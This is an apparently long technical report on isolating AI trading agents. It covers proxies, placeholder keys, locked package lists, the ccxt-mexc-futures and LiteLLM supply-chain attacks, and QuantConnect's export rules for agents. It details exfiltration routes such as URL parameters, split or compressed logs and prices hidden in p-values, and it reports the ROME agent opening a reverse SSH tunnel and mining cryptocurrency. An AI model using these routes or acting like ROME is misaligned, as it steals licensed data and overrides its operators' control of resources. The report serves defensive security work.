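Ghosh's Tracekit Box gives each agent a microVM with no network card, so the agent can't make DNS lookups. To reach a server, code in the microVM gives the server's name to a proxy, a go-between program on the host machine. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up the address itself. It refuses private addresses and the special addresses where cloud machines get their credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, because an attacker could otherwise point the name somewhere else between the check and the connection. If the name isn't on the allowlist, a person has two minutes to approve it. The proxy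 waits for that approval before looking up the name, because the lookup itself could leak data.

Broad allowlists can still let data leak out. Docker warns that the default allowlist for its microVM product includes every address ending in `googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models. One is file storage, so an attacker with a Google account could receive stolen data at a permitted address.

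A backtest on past prices can run without a network connection, as long as something outside the sandbox supplies the data. Pigment's first version could handle only a few thousand rows, but some customers had hundreds of thousands. The service that runs the Analyst's tools, which already had the storage keys, now downloads the data and copies it into the sandbox. The script therefore needs neither the keys nor a network connection. Blondel and colleagues moved 990,000 rows of two columns this way in under a second.

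The pairs job needs about 1.26 million prices (500 stocks over roughly 2,520 trading days). That is a little more than Pigment's largest test, and copying the prices in should take far less time than the job itself.

### Keys that never enter the sandbox

Some scripts must call a vendor while they run, for instance to fetch current quotes. These calls require a key, and isolation won't protect a key that is inside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an agent with too many permissions inside a container or microVM "still holds every key it was handed."

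One solution is to give the script a meaningless placeholder string instead of the real key. The script puts the placeholder in its request, which passes through a proxy outside the sandbox. If the request is going to the host that the key belongs to, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on. If an injected instruction makes the script send its "key" to another address, the attacker gets at most the placeholder.

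Most requests are encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt them before it can make the swap. To allow this, the operator installs a certificate in the sandbox that makes programs trust the proxy. Tracekit Box also removes the real key from replies, in case the vendor's server repeats it in an error message. The proxy is a valuable target for attackers because it holds the real keys and reads the traffic.

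Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a related design in which the proxy adds the key and the script gets no placeholder. They searched for keys in the sandbox's settings and files, and sent requests to hosts that should never receive a key. All 16 checks passed. This is evidence that the basic mechanism works, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker, because the checks were few and the authors work for the company that makes the product.

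In the same study, a connection to FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, failed because the proxy put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. No key leaked, but the agent got no data. Some cryptocurrency exchanges pose a harder problem because a program must use its secret key to calculate a signature for each request. A script that has only a placeholder calculates the wrong signature, and swapping in the real key afterwards doesn't correct it. The proxy would have to sign the request itself.

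Placeholders prevent an agent from stealing a key but not from misusing it. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives the example of a GitHub key that works only with GitHub's own address. An agent can still use it to publish private code on a public GitHub page. Similarly, a broker key that allows trading lets the script trade, even if the script never sees the key. The remedy is a key with fewer permissions, such as one that can only read prices. The proxy can also limit how often the agent makes requests and how much data each one carries, as the proxy in *Caging the Agents* (2026) does.

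### A fresh sandbox for each session

Pigment uses each pod for only one script. If it reused pods across customers, one customer's script could read a file that another's had left behind. For a trading service, that file might contain someone's positions. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) therefore recommends a new sandbox for every session.

Leftovers from earlier runs can do harm even when only one person uses the sandbox. Suppose a prompt injection on a news page makes a script change a few prices in a saved data file. Every later backtest that reads the file will use the false prices. An ordinary bug can have the same effect.

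Some products keep data between sessions by design. In Docker's microVM product, installed software survives a restart, and agents in different sandboxes can share a folder of instructions and scripts. A sandbox with write access to that folder can change what agents in the others later run. Docker calls this a "narrow exception" to isolation, but the operator of a trading agent that reads the web has good reason to leave the folder read-only or turn off sharing.

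Agents often load data in one script and analyse it in the next, but discarding the sandbox after every script means that each script has to load everything again. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can keep a sandbox open for one session, so that later scripts can reuse the libraries and variables already in memory.

A reasonable compromise for trading research is to use one sandbox per user and task, then run the final backtest in a new sandbox with the saved code and a clean copy of the data. If the result differs from the earlier one, something in the old sandbox affected the earlier result.

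Snapshots let new sandboxes start with little overhead, but they can make simulations repeat the same random numbers. If the snapshot was taken after a program had set up its random number generator, every copy will produce the same sequence unless it is given its own seed. An agent that starts 100 copies to test 100 random samples of pairs could then test one sample 100 times.

Deleting a sandbox also doesn't stop a thief from using a real key that a script has already sent out, because the key keeps working until its owner cancels it, as Nagashima notes.

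### Hundreds of short scripts, or one long job

Consider an agent that runs 300 short scripts in a day, each in a new sandbox. At the start-up times above, the waiting adds up to:

- Sandlock: about 2 seconds
- Firecracker from a snapshot: 21 seconds
- gVisor: 48 seconds
- Firecracker from boot: a little over 5 minutes

Loading libraries can take longer than any of these. Sivaraman and colleagues found that importing pandas, PyTorch or NLTK (a library for analysing text) took between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds each. Importing one of these libraries in each of 300 scripts would take 5 to 14 minutes. Restoring a gVisor sandbox from a snapshot with the library already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, or at most about two minutes for 300 scripts. An agent that runs many short scripts can therefore save more time by using such snapshots, or by keeping one sandbox for the session, than by switching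 from gVisor to weaker isolation.

The gain depends heavily on how long the scripts run. Sivaraman and colleagues replayed agents' code from three data-analysis benchmarks. Their system cut total running time by a factor of 13 on the benchmark with short snippets, but by a factor of only 1.2 on the two with longer code.

Start-up time hardly matters for one long job. The pairs test takes about 65 minutes on 32 cores, and booting a Firecracker microVM adds about one second, less than 0.03% of the run time. Saving that second is little reason to accept weaker isolation.

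The answer changes if the agent boots a new microVM for every pair. Testing one pair with 20 settings takes one second, so booting 124,750 microVMs would more than double the total work. The pairs all use the same code and prices, so isolating them from each other protects nothing. If the agent wants many parallel workers, it can load the prices once and copy the running sandbox. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made such copies 84 times faster. The copies share memory until one of them changes something, so 32 copies don't store the price table 32 times.

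Speed is therefore a weak reason for choosing light isolation, except when an agent runs very many tiny scripts that can't share a session. The choice should depend more on whose code might run and what else is on the machine. On a personal computer, Sandlock with no network access is a sensible minimum for an agent that works only with price files. If the agent also reads web pages, an attacker may influence the code it writes, so a microVM is worth the extra memory on a computer that holds saved passwords. A service that runs code for many customers needs gVisor or microVMs, because a kernel flaw could otherwise expose all of them.

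Blocking the network also prevents a script from downloading missing libraries, so the sandbox has to contain every library it needs before it starts, which is hard to plan. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them, the agent imported additional libraries after its first step.

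## The fake ccxt package: fixing the list of libraries in advance

An agent that lacks a library could install it with one command from PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI, and nobody reviews a first upload. In March 2025, someone was using PyPI to target people who trade cryptocurrency with Python.

ccxt is a popular, legitimate library that lets a program trade on many cryptocurrency exchanges. A package named `ccxt-mexc-futures` claimed to add futures trading (contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed now) on one of those exchanges, MEXC. According to JFrog's *Malicious PyPI Package Hijacks MEXC Orders, Steals Crypto Tokens*, a security company's analysis of the code, it sent users' orders and credentials to the attackers instead.

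OSV's *Malicious code in ccxt-mexc-futures (PyPI)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates from 10 March 2025 and lists five versions of the package. By April the package was no longer on PyPI, and The Hacker News' *Malicious PyPI Package Targets* (2025) reported at least 1,065 downloads. The 93 million downloads in JFrog's report are for the real ccxt. Security scanners also download packages, so the number of victims may be much smaller than the number of downloads. Neither JFrog nor The Hacker News reports how much money anyone lost.

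### How it redirected orders

ccxt keeps the web addresses for each exchange in a function called `describe`, and a function called `sign` uses the customer's keys to sign each request. The fake package replaced both. It then worked like this:

1. Hidden code downloaded a settings file from a web address that contained "mexc" but didn't belong to MEXC.
2. The settings pointed futures orders to `greentreeone.com`, a site posing as MEXC.
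3. When the user's program placed or cancelled such an order, the new `sign` function sent the request and the user's credentials to that site.
4. The settings also changed the meaning of one error code from "BadRequest" to "OrderFilled", so a failed order looked like a successful one.

Other requests still went through the original MEXC code, so the rest of the program kept working. The false "OrderFilled" would be especially bad for an agent, which might record a position it didn't have and base its next trades on that position.

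The attackers had also disguised the code as a long encoded string. The addresses came from a downloaded file, so the attackers could change the destination without publishing a new version.

### Why a library can reach keys and orders

A library runs inside the program that imports it, so it can read that program's memory and replace functions in other libraries. A charting library has the same access as one that places orders. An exchange library can get the keys without searching for them, because the program passes them to it for signing.

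Malicious code may also run during installation, when some packages execute a setup script. An agent can therefore trigger an attack by installing a library that it never imports.

A sandbox with no network access and no real keys would have prevented the fake package from stealing anything. But the program that places orders runs outside that sandbox and needs a connection to the exchange and a way to sign requests. Its libraries therefore need at least as much care as those used for analysis.

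### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes write code that requires a nonexistent package. An attacker can look for these invented names, publish malware under one of them, and wait for another user's model to write code that requires it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models name packages that don't exist. In the study, 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some prompts were questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

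In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, about the same as the commercial models in the earlier study, though the open model was no longer worse than the others. Small open models, which a trader might run at home to keep a strategy private, still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), two DeepSeek models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters invented 35.6% and 12.6% of the Python packages they named.

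These rates probably overstate the risk for the pairs test, which needs only a few very common libraries. Churilov also didn't test agents that can look up a name before using it.

Looking up the name isn't enough, because an attacker may already have published a package under it, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. Such registrations seem to be rare so far. Of the 2,282 names invented by the models Churilov tested, someone registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers also reserve such names to protect people, so some of the other 24 may be harmless. But 104 of the names came from all five models, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

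Even correct code can lead to the wrong package, because the name in an import statement often differs from the name on PyPI. A script that uses the machine-learning library scikit-learn contains `import sklearn`. If the library is missing, Python gives an error that there is no module named `sklearn`, and the obvious response is to install `sklearn`. On PyPI, that is an obsolete placeholder with instructions to install `scikit-learn` instead. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that the placeholder still had about 1.8 million downloads in a month.

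Bagmar and Saraf tested whether coding agents notice bad packages when setting up a project. The agents caught almost all obvious misspellings, but were less reliable with plausible names such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`. Most agents also installed packages from an untrusted server when the project's instructions pointed there. In 270 runs involving a package version with a known vulnerability, no agent refused to install it. An automatic check of the name, source and version before installation closed most of these gaps, so the check shouldn't be left to the model.

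### When the name is correct

LiteLLM is a genuine library that many agents use to call models from different companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI under its real name. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a server with "litellm" in its address. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that it also searched for cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when building their software.

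Some users never chose to install LiteLLM. Their agent software depended on it without specifying a version, so the installer fetched the latest one.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times and quarantined 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM's developers put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the download count better, because LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes. PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image specified exact versions of its libraries, and its users were not affected.

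Attackers have compromised a trading library in the same way. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1* (2026) records that an attacker took over a PyPI account and uploaded version 1.1.5.post1 of `dydx-v4-client`, which programs use to trade on the dYdX exchange. A program that required exactly version 1.1.5 would not have installed the upload, but one that accepted 1.1.5 or later could have.

### Fixing the list, step by step

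The operator can fix the list of libraries by building an image, a saved set of files from which every new sandbox starts. The operator installs the libraries while building the image, on a machine that has no trading keys or licensed data. Past scripts are a good guide to which libraries to include. For the pairs test, the list might be NumPy, pandas and statsmodels, which has the statistical test that SysTradeBench's list leaves out. The list should be in the agents' instructions so that they know which libraries are available.

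The list should include the packages that statsmodels brings in, such as SciPy and patsy, because these can carry malware too. A lock file records every package, its exact version and a hash of the file to download. The installer calculates the hash of the file it receives and stops if it doesn't match. PyPI points out that `pip freeze` doesn't produce a lock file, because it records versions without hashes. Versions alone aren't enough because one version can consist of several files, so an attacker who takes over an account may be able to add a malicious file to an old version. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Willison (2026), but hashes also protect against files added during the first 14 days.

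A hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone made the list. A lock file made during the LiteLLM attack could have recorded the hash of the malware, and every later installation would have passed the check. Waiting before accepting new releases helps. PyPI gives three days as an example, and Willison calls such waiting periods "our best defense right now". Three days would have been long enough for LiteLLM, but a little-used package like the fake ccxt extension may go unnoticed for longer. Waiting also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exemption.

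An **internal mirror** is the operator's own server with copies of the approved files. It should replace PyPI in the installer's settings, because an installer that can use both takes the highest version it finds on either. Bagmar and Saraf used this in one of their attacks, where an added server offered version 99.0.0 of pytest, a common testing tool. A mirror that automatically copies everything from PyPI is little help, because it copies the malware too. One person with a laptop doesn't need a server, since a folder of approved files and a lock file do the same job.

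**The sandbox should not allow installation at run time.** It has no network connection, and its library folder is read-only. When an import fails, the error message should list the available libraries so that the model can rewrite its script. However, a model without statsmodels may write its own version of a statistical test and get it subtly wrong, and the backtest will still run. If agents keep rewriting the same function, the library that contains it probably belongs on the list.

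The agent can request a new library by naming it and explaining what it is for, but a person should decide whether to allow it. If the agent had asked for `ccxt-mexc-futures`, the reviewer could have checked ccxt's documentation and found that ccxt already supports MEXC. The publisher's account name would not have helped, because the attackers had called their account "mexc". The disguised code would have been a clear reason to refuse, and so would the package's purpose, since a backtest on saved prices doesn't need to place orders.

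If the reviewer approves a library, the operator adds it to the lock file, builds a new image and reruns a few old backtests. Changed results may mean that a new version calculates something differently. The operator should keep the old image so that earlier research can be repeated exactly.

### The case for letting agents install what they need

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* describes LLM-in-Sandbox, which has the opposite policy. The sandbox starts with Python and basic scientific libraries such as NumPy and SciPy. It has internet access, and the models install anything else themselves. Seven models answered questions in six fields, once in plain text and once with the sandbox.

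The appeal of letting models install packages is clearest in chemistry, where they used outside resources, such as new packages and downloads, in 18.4% of their turns, more than in any other field. In one task, a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone, so it installed Java and OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into structures. Few people would have thought to include OPSIN in a general-purpose image.

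The six stronger models gained an average of 4.3 percentage points in chemistry and 8.2 in mathematics, but GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine and the weakest model lost 13.5 in mathematics. More importantly, the comparison was with a model that had no computer. Nobody ran the same sandbox with a fixed list of libraries, so we can't tell how much the models gained from installing software. Mathematics relied most on calculation and gained more than chemistry, which suggests that much of the benefit came from being able to run code.

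Installing on demand also saves storage. LLM-in-Sandbox uses one image of about 1.1 GB for everything, while storing separate images for each task can take up to 6 TB in total in software-engineering work. The saving matters less for trading research, where most tasks can share one image. Installing on demand can waste time, though. In the chemistry example, the model first installed a different package, but it wouldn't load because it conflicted with the installed version of NumPy. Whoever builds a fixed image has to solve such conflicts only once.

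The pairs test would lose almost nothing from a fixed list. The tasks that lose most are those whose needs nobody can predict:

- reading an unusual file format, such as weather data for a strategy in crop futures
- reproducing a published strategy that depends on old versions of several libraries
- comparing forecasting methods that came out last week

A list that is too short can also drive people away from sandboxes. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. One obstacle was having to set up tools from scratch. The survey was informal and drew largely on Prasakis's own contacts, but the complaint is plausible. An image with more tools preinstalled would remove much of that work, and people have less reason to bypass reviewers who answer requests within a day.

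For tasks that need new tools, the operator can provide a second, temporary sandbox where the agent may install packages freely. It should contain no keys and only public or made-up data. Licensed prices should stay out because any package the agent installs could copy them out over the open connection. The operator should delete the sandbox afterwards. If a library proves useful there, it can go through the review before the agent uses it on real data.

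## QuantConnect's data rules: letting an agent use data it may not take out

A sandbox with fixed libraries and no network connection can still let data out in one way, through the printed output that the model has to read. If a script prints licensed prices, they leave the sandbox with the rest of the output.

QuantConnect, which hosts trading research, faces this problem on a large scale. Its clients write strategies and run them on its servers, next to market data it licenses from exchanges and data vendors. According to its *Security and IP*, the company was founded in 2012 and has served more than 200,000 clients.

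QuantConnect also offers agents that do much of this work. They load data, write strategy code, run backtests and notebooks (documents that combine code with its output), read the results and decide what to do next, according to QuantConnect's *Agents*. They run on QuantConnect's servers, for hours if necessary, but can use another company's model. Clients with a paid agent plan can use their own account with an outside model provider, according to *Bring Your Own Key*.

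Clients can also connect a program on their own computer, such as the code editor Cursor, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models tools. One of the tools listed in QuantConnect's *Key Concepts* runs a notebook cell and returns its output, so whatever the cell prints goes to a model outside QuantConnect.

### Why the data has to stay

QuantConnect's licences allow clients to use the data only inside its platform, according to its *Terms and Conditions* (2026). In return, clients get the data for a fraction of its direct cost. Jared Broad, QuantConnect's founder, valued the data on the free plan at $300,000 in a forum thread started by a customer, Lee Allen.

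Two exchange operators' published terms illustrate the pressure on companies that host market data. Nasdaq's *Data* (2024), a policy on using its data with AI, requires licensees to control access with a technical system that Nasdaq can audit. A licensee that fails to control access owes fees for all the data on its network.

CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, treats a failure to prevent unauthorised use of its data as a material breach (*Market Data License Agreement Updates*, 2026). If an audit can't establish how much use a licensee failed to report, CME may charge as if every device with access had used the data throughout the audited period. CME also maintains that it still owns old prices, so a backtest on ten-year-old data isn't exempt.

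QuantConnect's own contracts may differ, but terms like these would explain why it forbids even small exports.

### What counts as taking data out

The ban covers the data itself and anything from which someone could reconstruct or approximate it. It applies even if the data is available elsewhere or the purpose is academic. QuantConnect counts all of these as exports:

- writing prices to logs, error messages or charts
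- attaching prices to orders as tags (short notes stored with each order)
- downloading files from the Object Store, the platform's file storage
- sending data out by network request, email or text message
- copying values from the screen, including by screenshot
- encoding or compressing data, or splitting it across backtests or accounts
- designing orders so that their results reveal the data

Clients may take out their source code, the signals from their live strategies, and summary results such as statistics, order history and the equity curve, which shows the account's value over time. They can also buy download licences for some datasets, but according to QuantConnect's *Downloading Data*, they may use that data only inside their own organisation and only with LEAN, QuantConnect's backtesting software.

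Some of these distinctions are hard to make. QuantConnect recommends order tags for storing a strategy's signals, but putting a price in the same tag counts as an export. It also suggests plotting a price series to look for gaps or spikes, although it lists writing prices to charts as an export. A person can probably work out that looking at the chart is fine and taking it off the platform is not, but an agent might not.

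It is also unclear whether an agent may print prices on QuantConnect's servers if another company's model then reads them. The terms forbid retrieving data through MCP but don't specifically mention this case. When QuantConnect released its assistant Mia V2, it wrote that keeping the MCP connection inside its cloud let it comply with its licences. The cautious choice is not to print prices.

The rules have also changed quickly. QuantConnect's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the company published its data-use page on 6 October 2026, added rules for AI agents the next day and tightened the page on 20 October. The terms, last updated on 8 October, let clients store platform data in project files and notebooks, but the documentation now allows only code in both, so an agent that has read only the terms could break the newer rule.

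### Rules addressed to agents

The 13 agent rules begin "If you're an AI agent that works on QuantConnect". Several repeat the export ban for particular routes. Others cover what an agent should do when something blocks it. It must not rename or reroute code the platform has flagged, and if the official route can't supply a file, it must stop and report this. It must also stop if it isn't sure a task complies.

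One rule forbids agents from resuming "any earlier extraction or packaging task". Such specific wording suggests that QuantConnect had seen agents do this, though the company doesn't describe an incident.

The rules have no effect on an agent that never reads them. A client can copy them into the system prompt, the instructions that QuantConnect's agents read every time they start. Putting them in a "skill", a file of reusable instructions, would work less well because agents load a skill only when a task seems to need it. Even in the system prompt, the rules would not reliably constrain an agent, just as the trading rules in LiveMACE's prompts did not.

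Under the terms, the client is responsible if an agent breaks the rules, even if nobody asked the agent to do it, it misunderstood a prompt, or it had never seen the terms. QuantConnect can close all the client's accounts without a refund and claim at least the list price of the data in damages, plus legal costs. The terms limit QuantConnect's own liability to a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater, but they set no limit on what a client owes for exporting data.

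QuantConnect tells clients to review the code their agents write and the requests those agents make. This is difficult when an agent works unattended for hours. Clients who can't review everything need automatic limits.

### What the software enforces

QuantConnect gives each agent separate read and write permissions in nine areas: files, backtests, optimisation, research notebooks, live trading, storage, data, notifications and the task board. The harness enforces these permissions by withholding the tools an agent isn't allowed to use. An agent running the pairs test needs to write files and run backtests or notebooks, but not to trade or send messages.

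Live trading requires explicit write permission. The deployment tool on the agents' published list starts only paper trading, which uses simulated money. But the same group includes a tool that closes all of a live strategy's positions at market prices, so write permission could be costly even for an agent that can't start live trading. The task board also has a tool for starting other agents, so a client who withholds live trading from one agent should check the permissions of any agent it can start.

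In chat mode, a person sees each proposed edit to a file or notebook and must approve it. This is a useful check on the code, but it doesn't cover agents that run unattended.

A permission can also allow more than its name suggests. The data group includes tools for looking up datasets, but also one that fetches any web page. An agent can send data out in a web address, just as it can in a DNS lookup. If it requests `example.com/?p=187.23`, the site's owner receives the price, 187.23. QuantConnect's *Create Agent* documents a setting that lists an agent's tools individually, so a client can leave out the web-fetching tool.

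The Object Store has a firmer limit. According to QuantConnect's *Object Store*, clients can download files only if they are on the Institution plan, the highest tier, and have signed an agreement on derived data. Even then, they can download only files such as trained models, never raw prices. The platform can't distinguish a client's own files from licensed data, so it blocks both. This is inconvenient for clients who want their uploads back, but QuantConnect doesn't have to judge what each file contains.

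| Control | How it works | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Object Store block | Software refuses downloads | Values that a notebook reads from a stored file and prints |
| Agent permissions | The harness withholds tools | Values in the output of tools the agent has |
| Log quotas | Software limits how much log text a client can get | Anything below the limit |
| Rules for agents | The agent has to read and follow them | Anything, if the agent ignores them |
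| Monitoring | QuantConnect inspects code, logs, stored files and requests | Data that leaves before anyone notices |

Monitoring works only if reviewers can understand the code, so QuantConnect forbids clients from disguising it, for example by encoding it, as the fake ccxt package did. Clients who want to keep a strategy private can use the platform's encryption.

### How much a log quota can stop

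A US stock trading day has 390 minutes, and a year has about 252 trading days. One stock's closing prices for every minute of a year are therefore 98,280 values, which take up about 0.79 MB at eight bytes each.

QuantConnect's *Resources* lists the log quotas for each plan. A free account gets 10 KB per backtest, enough for 1,250 of these values, so the whole year would take 79 backtests. The daily quota of 3 MB wouldn't prevent this, since it is enough for three such stocks. The free plan also adds a 20-second delay before each backtest, but that adds up to only 26 minutes for all 79.

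| Plan | Log quota per backtest | Log quota per day | Backtests to log one stock's year | Complete stock-years per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 KB | 3 MB | 79 | 3 |
| Quant Researcher | 100 KB | 3 MB | 8 | 3 |
| Team | 1 MB | 10 MB | 1 | 12 |
| Trading Firm | 5 MB | 50 MB | 1 | 63 |
| Institution | No limit | No limit | 1 | No limit |

Compression makes the job easier. A price usually moves by only a few cents in a minute, so a script could record each change in one byte instead of the full price in eight. Converting the bytes to text for the log adds about a third to their size, and the year's prices would then fit into 14 free backtests. QuantConnect forbids compression, encoding and splitting, but the quota limits only the number of bytes.

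The quota protects a whole library much better. Minute closes for all 500 stocks in the running example take up 393 MB uncompressed. Taking them out would require about 131 days under the free quota, which gives QuantConnect time to notice. On the Trading Firm plan, it would require about eight days.

Broad told another customer, Christian Peters, that paid accounts get larger quotas because a credit card lets QuantConnect verify who the client is. Verifying identity is a reasonable way to deter people, who can lose their accounts or face a claim for damages. It is less useful against an agent that follows an injected instruction, because the honest client's larger quota lets the attacker take out more data.

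In the thread started by Allen, Broad explained that a strategy can write almost unlimited logs, and that the quota counts only the lines a client views or the files a client exports. This is sensible because the data hasn't left the platform until someone reads it. But the published quotas apply to backtest logs, and notebook output reaches the model by a different route. Anyone building a similar platform should count every route towards one total.

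### Leaks through permitted results

A backtest's results can reveal prices even without logs. If a strategy buys one share of a stock every minute, its order history records a purchase price for each minute, which closely follows the stock's market price. Covering one stock for a year takes 98,280 orders. QuantConnect's *Tier Features* lists a limit of 10 million orders per backtest on the Quant Researcher plan, enough to cover about 100 stocks for a year.

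QuantConnect forbids orders designed to reveal data, and a reviewer would probably notice such an odd strategy. The equity curve is a harder case because even an ordinary strategy can reveal prices through it. The example task in the *Create Agent* documentation is "Build a buy and hold strategy for SPY". SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The account's value in that backtest rises and falls with the fund's price, so anyone who knows one SPY price can estimate the others from the curve.

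This is an ordinary strategy, and its equity curve is on the list of things clients may take out. The same curve would break the rules if someone had run the backtest to copy the prices. A filter that checks only the output can't distinguish these cases, which may be why the terms require results to come from "the normal course" of developing a strategy. A platform can reduce such leaks by giving fewer points on the curve or rounding the values, but clients' results would then be less accurate.

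### Returning a verdict instead of the values

QuantConnect advises clients to check data inside the cloud and print only the result. For example, a script might count the missing days in a price series and print "3".

The same approach suits the pairs test. The answer could take the form of this example from the *Agents* documentation: `{"stationary": true, "p_value": 0.03}`. "Stationary" means the gap between the two prices keeps returning to its average, and a low p-value means such a result would be unlikely if the gap didn't.

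Returning a p-value for each of the 2,495,000 tests would still take about 20 MB, or nearly seven days of the free log quota. A list of the best 100 pairs, with a rounded figure for each, takes a few kilobytes. The script should also report how many tests it ran, because some of the 100 will look good by chance.

QuantConnect lets clients fix the format of an agent's answer, but this doesn't keep prices from the model. The format applies only to the agent's final answer, and by then the model may have read thousands of prices in a notebook's output. Protecting the data requires a filter between the script and the model.

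A fixed format also doesn't guarantee an honest answer. A script could return a p-value of 0.018723 to leak a price of $187.23. Rounding p-values to two decimal places makes this much less useful because it leaves only 101 possible values. It is safer still to calculate the verdict with code that the agent can't change.

QuantConnect's results analyser checks every backtest and gives the agent a list of problems, such as orders filled at prices an hour or more old, or returns that could easily be due to chance. The agent gets these findings without printing the underlying data. However, each finding includes a sample from the logs or orders, so the analyser's output can still contain some prices.

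Verdicts can also leak data if an agent can ask enough questions. A price below $1,000, in whole cents, has 100,000 possible values. An agent can find it with 17 yes-or-no questions by first asking whether it is above $500, then halving the remaining range each time. Getting a year of minute closes this way would take about 1.67 million answers. This is far slower than printing the prices, but a platform that relies on verdicts should still limit the number of questions.

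### The cost to debugging

An agent that sees only a test's result can miss errors in the data behind it. Suppose a company splits each share in two, which halves the price overnight, and the data isn't adjusted for the split. The pairs test may then report that the stock no longer moves with its partner. Anyone looking at the prices would notice the sudden drop, but an agent that gets only `"stationary": false` has no reason to doubt the result.

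Extra checks can recover some of this information. For example, the script could report the number of missing days, repeated prices and one-day moves of more than 40%. But each check catches only a problem that someone anticipated.

Some QuantConnect customers have found its limits frustrating. Allen ran out of log quota after half an hour of work, a day after upgrading to a $60-a-month plan. David Vogt upgraded to the Team plan because of the limits, but hit them again the next day after 15 to 20 downloads of logs and trades, and wrote that he couldn't "lose a whole day of work."

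Staff recommended the debugger, which lets a person pause a strategy and inspect its values inside the cloud. They also suggested saving logs to the Object Store and analysing them in a notebook there. This advice is less useful for agents, because the published list of agent tools doesn't include a debugger and an agent can see values in a notebook only if they are printed for the model.

The staff also suggested running backtests on a local computer with randomly generated data. This suits agents better because they can print made-up prices in full. An agent could generate two stocks that move together, add a share split to one, and test whether its script detects the split. If the script then fails only on the real data, a person can look at the chart in the cloud or buy a small sample of the data. Broad estimated that buying enough data for spot checks could cost as little as $600 to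 $1,000.

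## The ROME incident: an agent that used its GPUs for mining

An agent can misuse a sandbox without taking any data out, by using the machine's computing power for something nobody asked for. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports that an agent used the researchers' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during model training. Mining means doing calculations that a cryptocurrency network pays for.

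The paper presents ROME, a model for software and command-line tasks. ROME has 30 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a sandbox and gets a reward when its solution passes the tests. ROME was not a trading agent, but a trading agent that runs its own code needs the same limits.

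### How the researchers found it

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included probes of the internal network and what looked like mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several runs.

They then compared the alert times with their training records. The unusual traffic coincided with specific task attempts in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the model had issued the commands that caused it.

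In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control another computer over a network. Firewalls usually block unsolicited incoming connections but allow many outgoing ones. A reverse tunnel starts as an outgoing connection, and the outside computer can then send commands back through it. The agent also diverted GPUs to mining, which reduced the capacity available for training and raised costs. The account doesn't include figures for the GPU time lost or the money earned.

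### Why it happened is unclear

The task prompts contained no request for a tunnel or for mining, and the tasks required neither. *Let It Flow* calls both "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. This could mean that the model took up mining to achieve some other goal, or that training happened to reward sequences of commands that included it. The account doesn't reproduce the commands or the model's reasoning, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

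The logs are good evidence that a model issued the commands, but weaker evidence of why it issued them. A prompt injection in a code repository could have produced much the same logs, and the account doesn't mention a check for one.

It is also uncertain which model did the mining. The Block and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) both name ROME. The paper mentions only "the agent", in a section about collecting training examples, which the researchers did by running several models. Its references to reinforcement learning suggest it was ROME, though.

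### Which limits were missing

At least one connection to an unknown outside address succeeded, so the outbound network rules were either too loose or didn't work. The agent's code could also reach GPUs the researchers had set aside for training. The first warning came from the firewall, not from monitoring of GPU use.

The researchers' sandbox software, ROCK, can set network policies and resource limits for each sandbox. The account doesn't give the settings in force at the time, but having these controls available evidently didn't prevent the mining.

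The paper describes how the researchers responded through training. They sorted the unsafe behaviour in their logs into categories, then built tasks with traps hidden in prompts, repositories and tool descriptions. For example, one code-editing task nudges the agent towards changing protected system files. They also trained the model on examples of safe behaviour. Axios reports that they added tighter restrictions too, but doesn't specify them.

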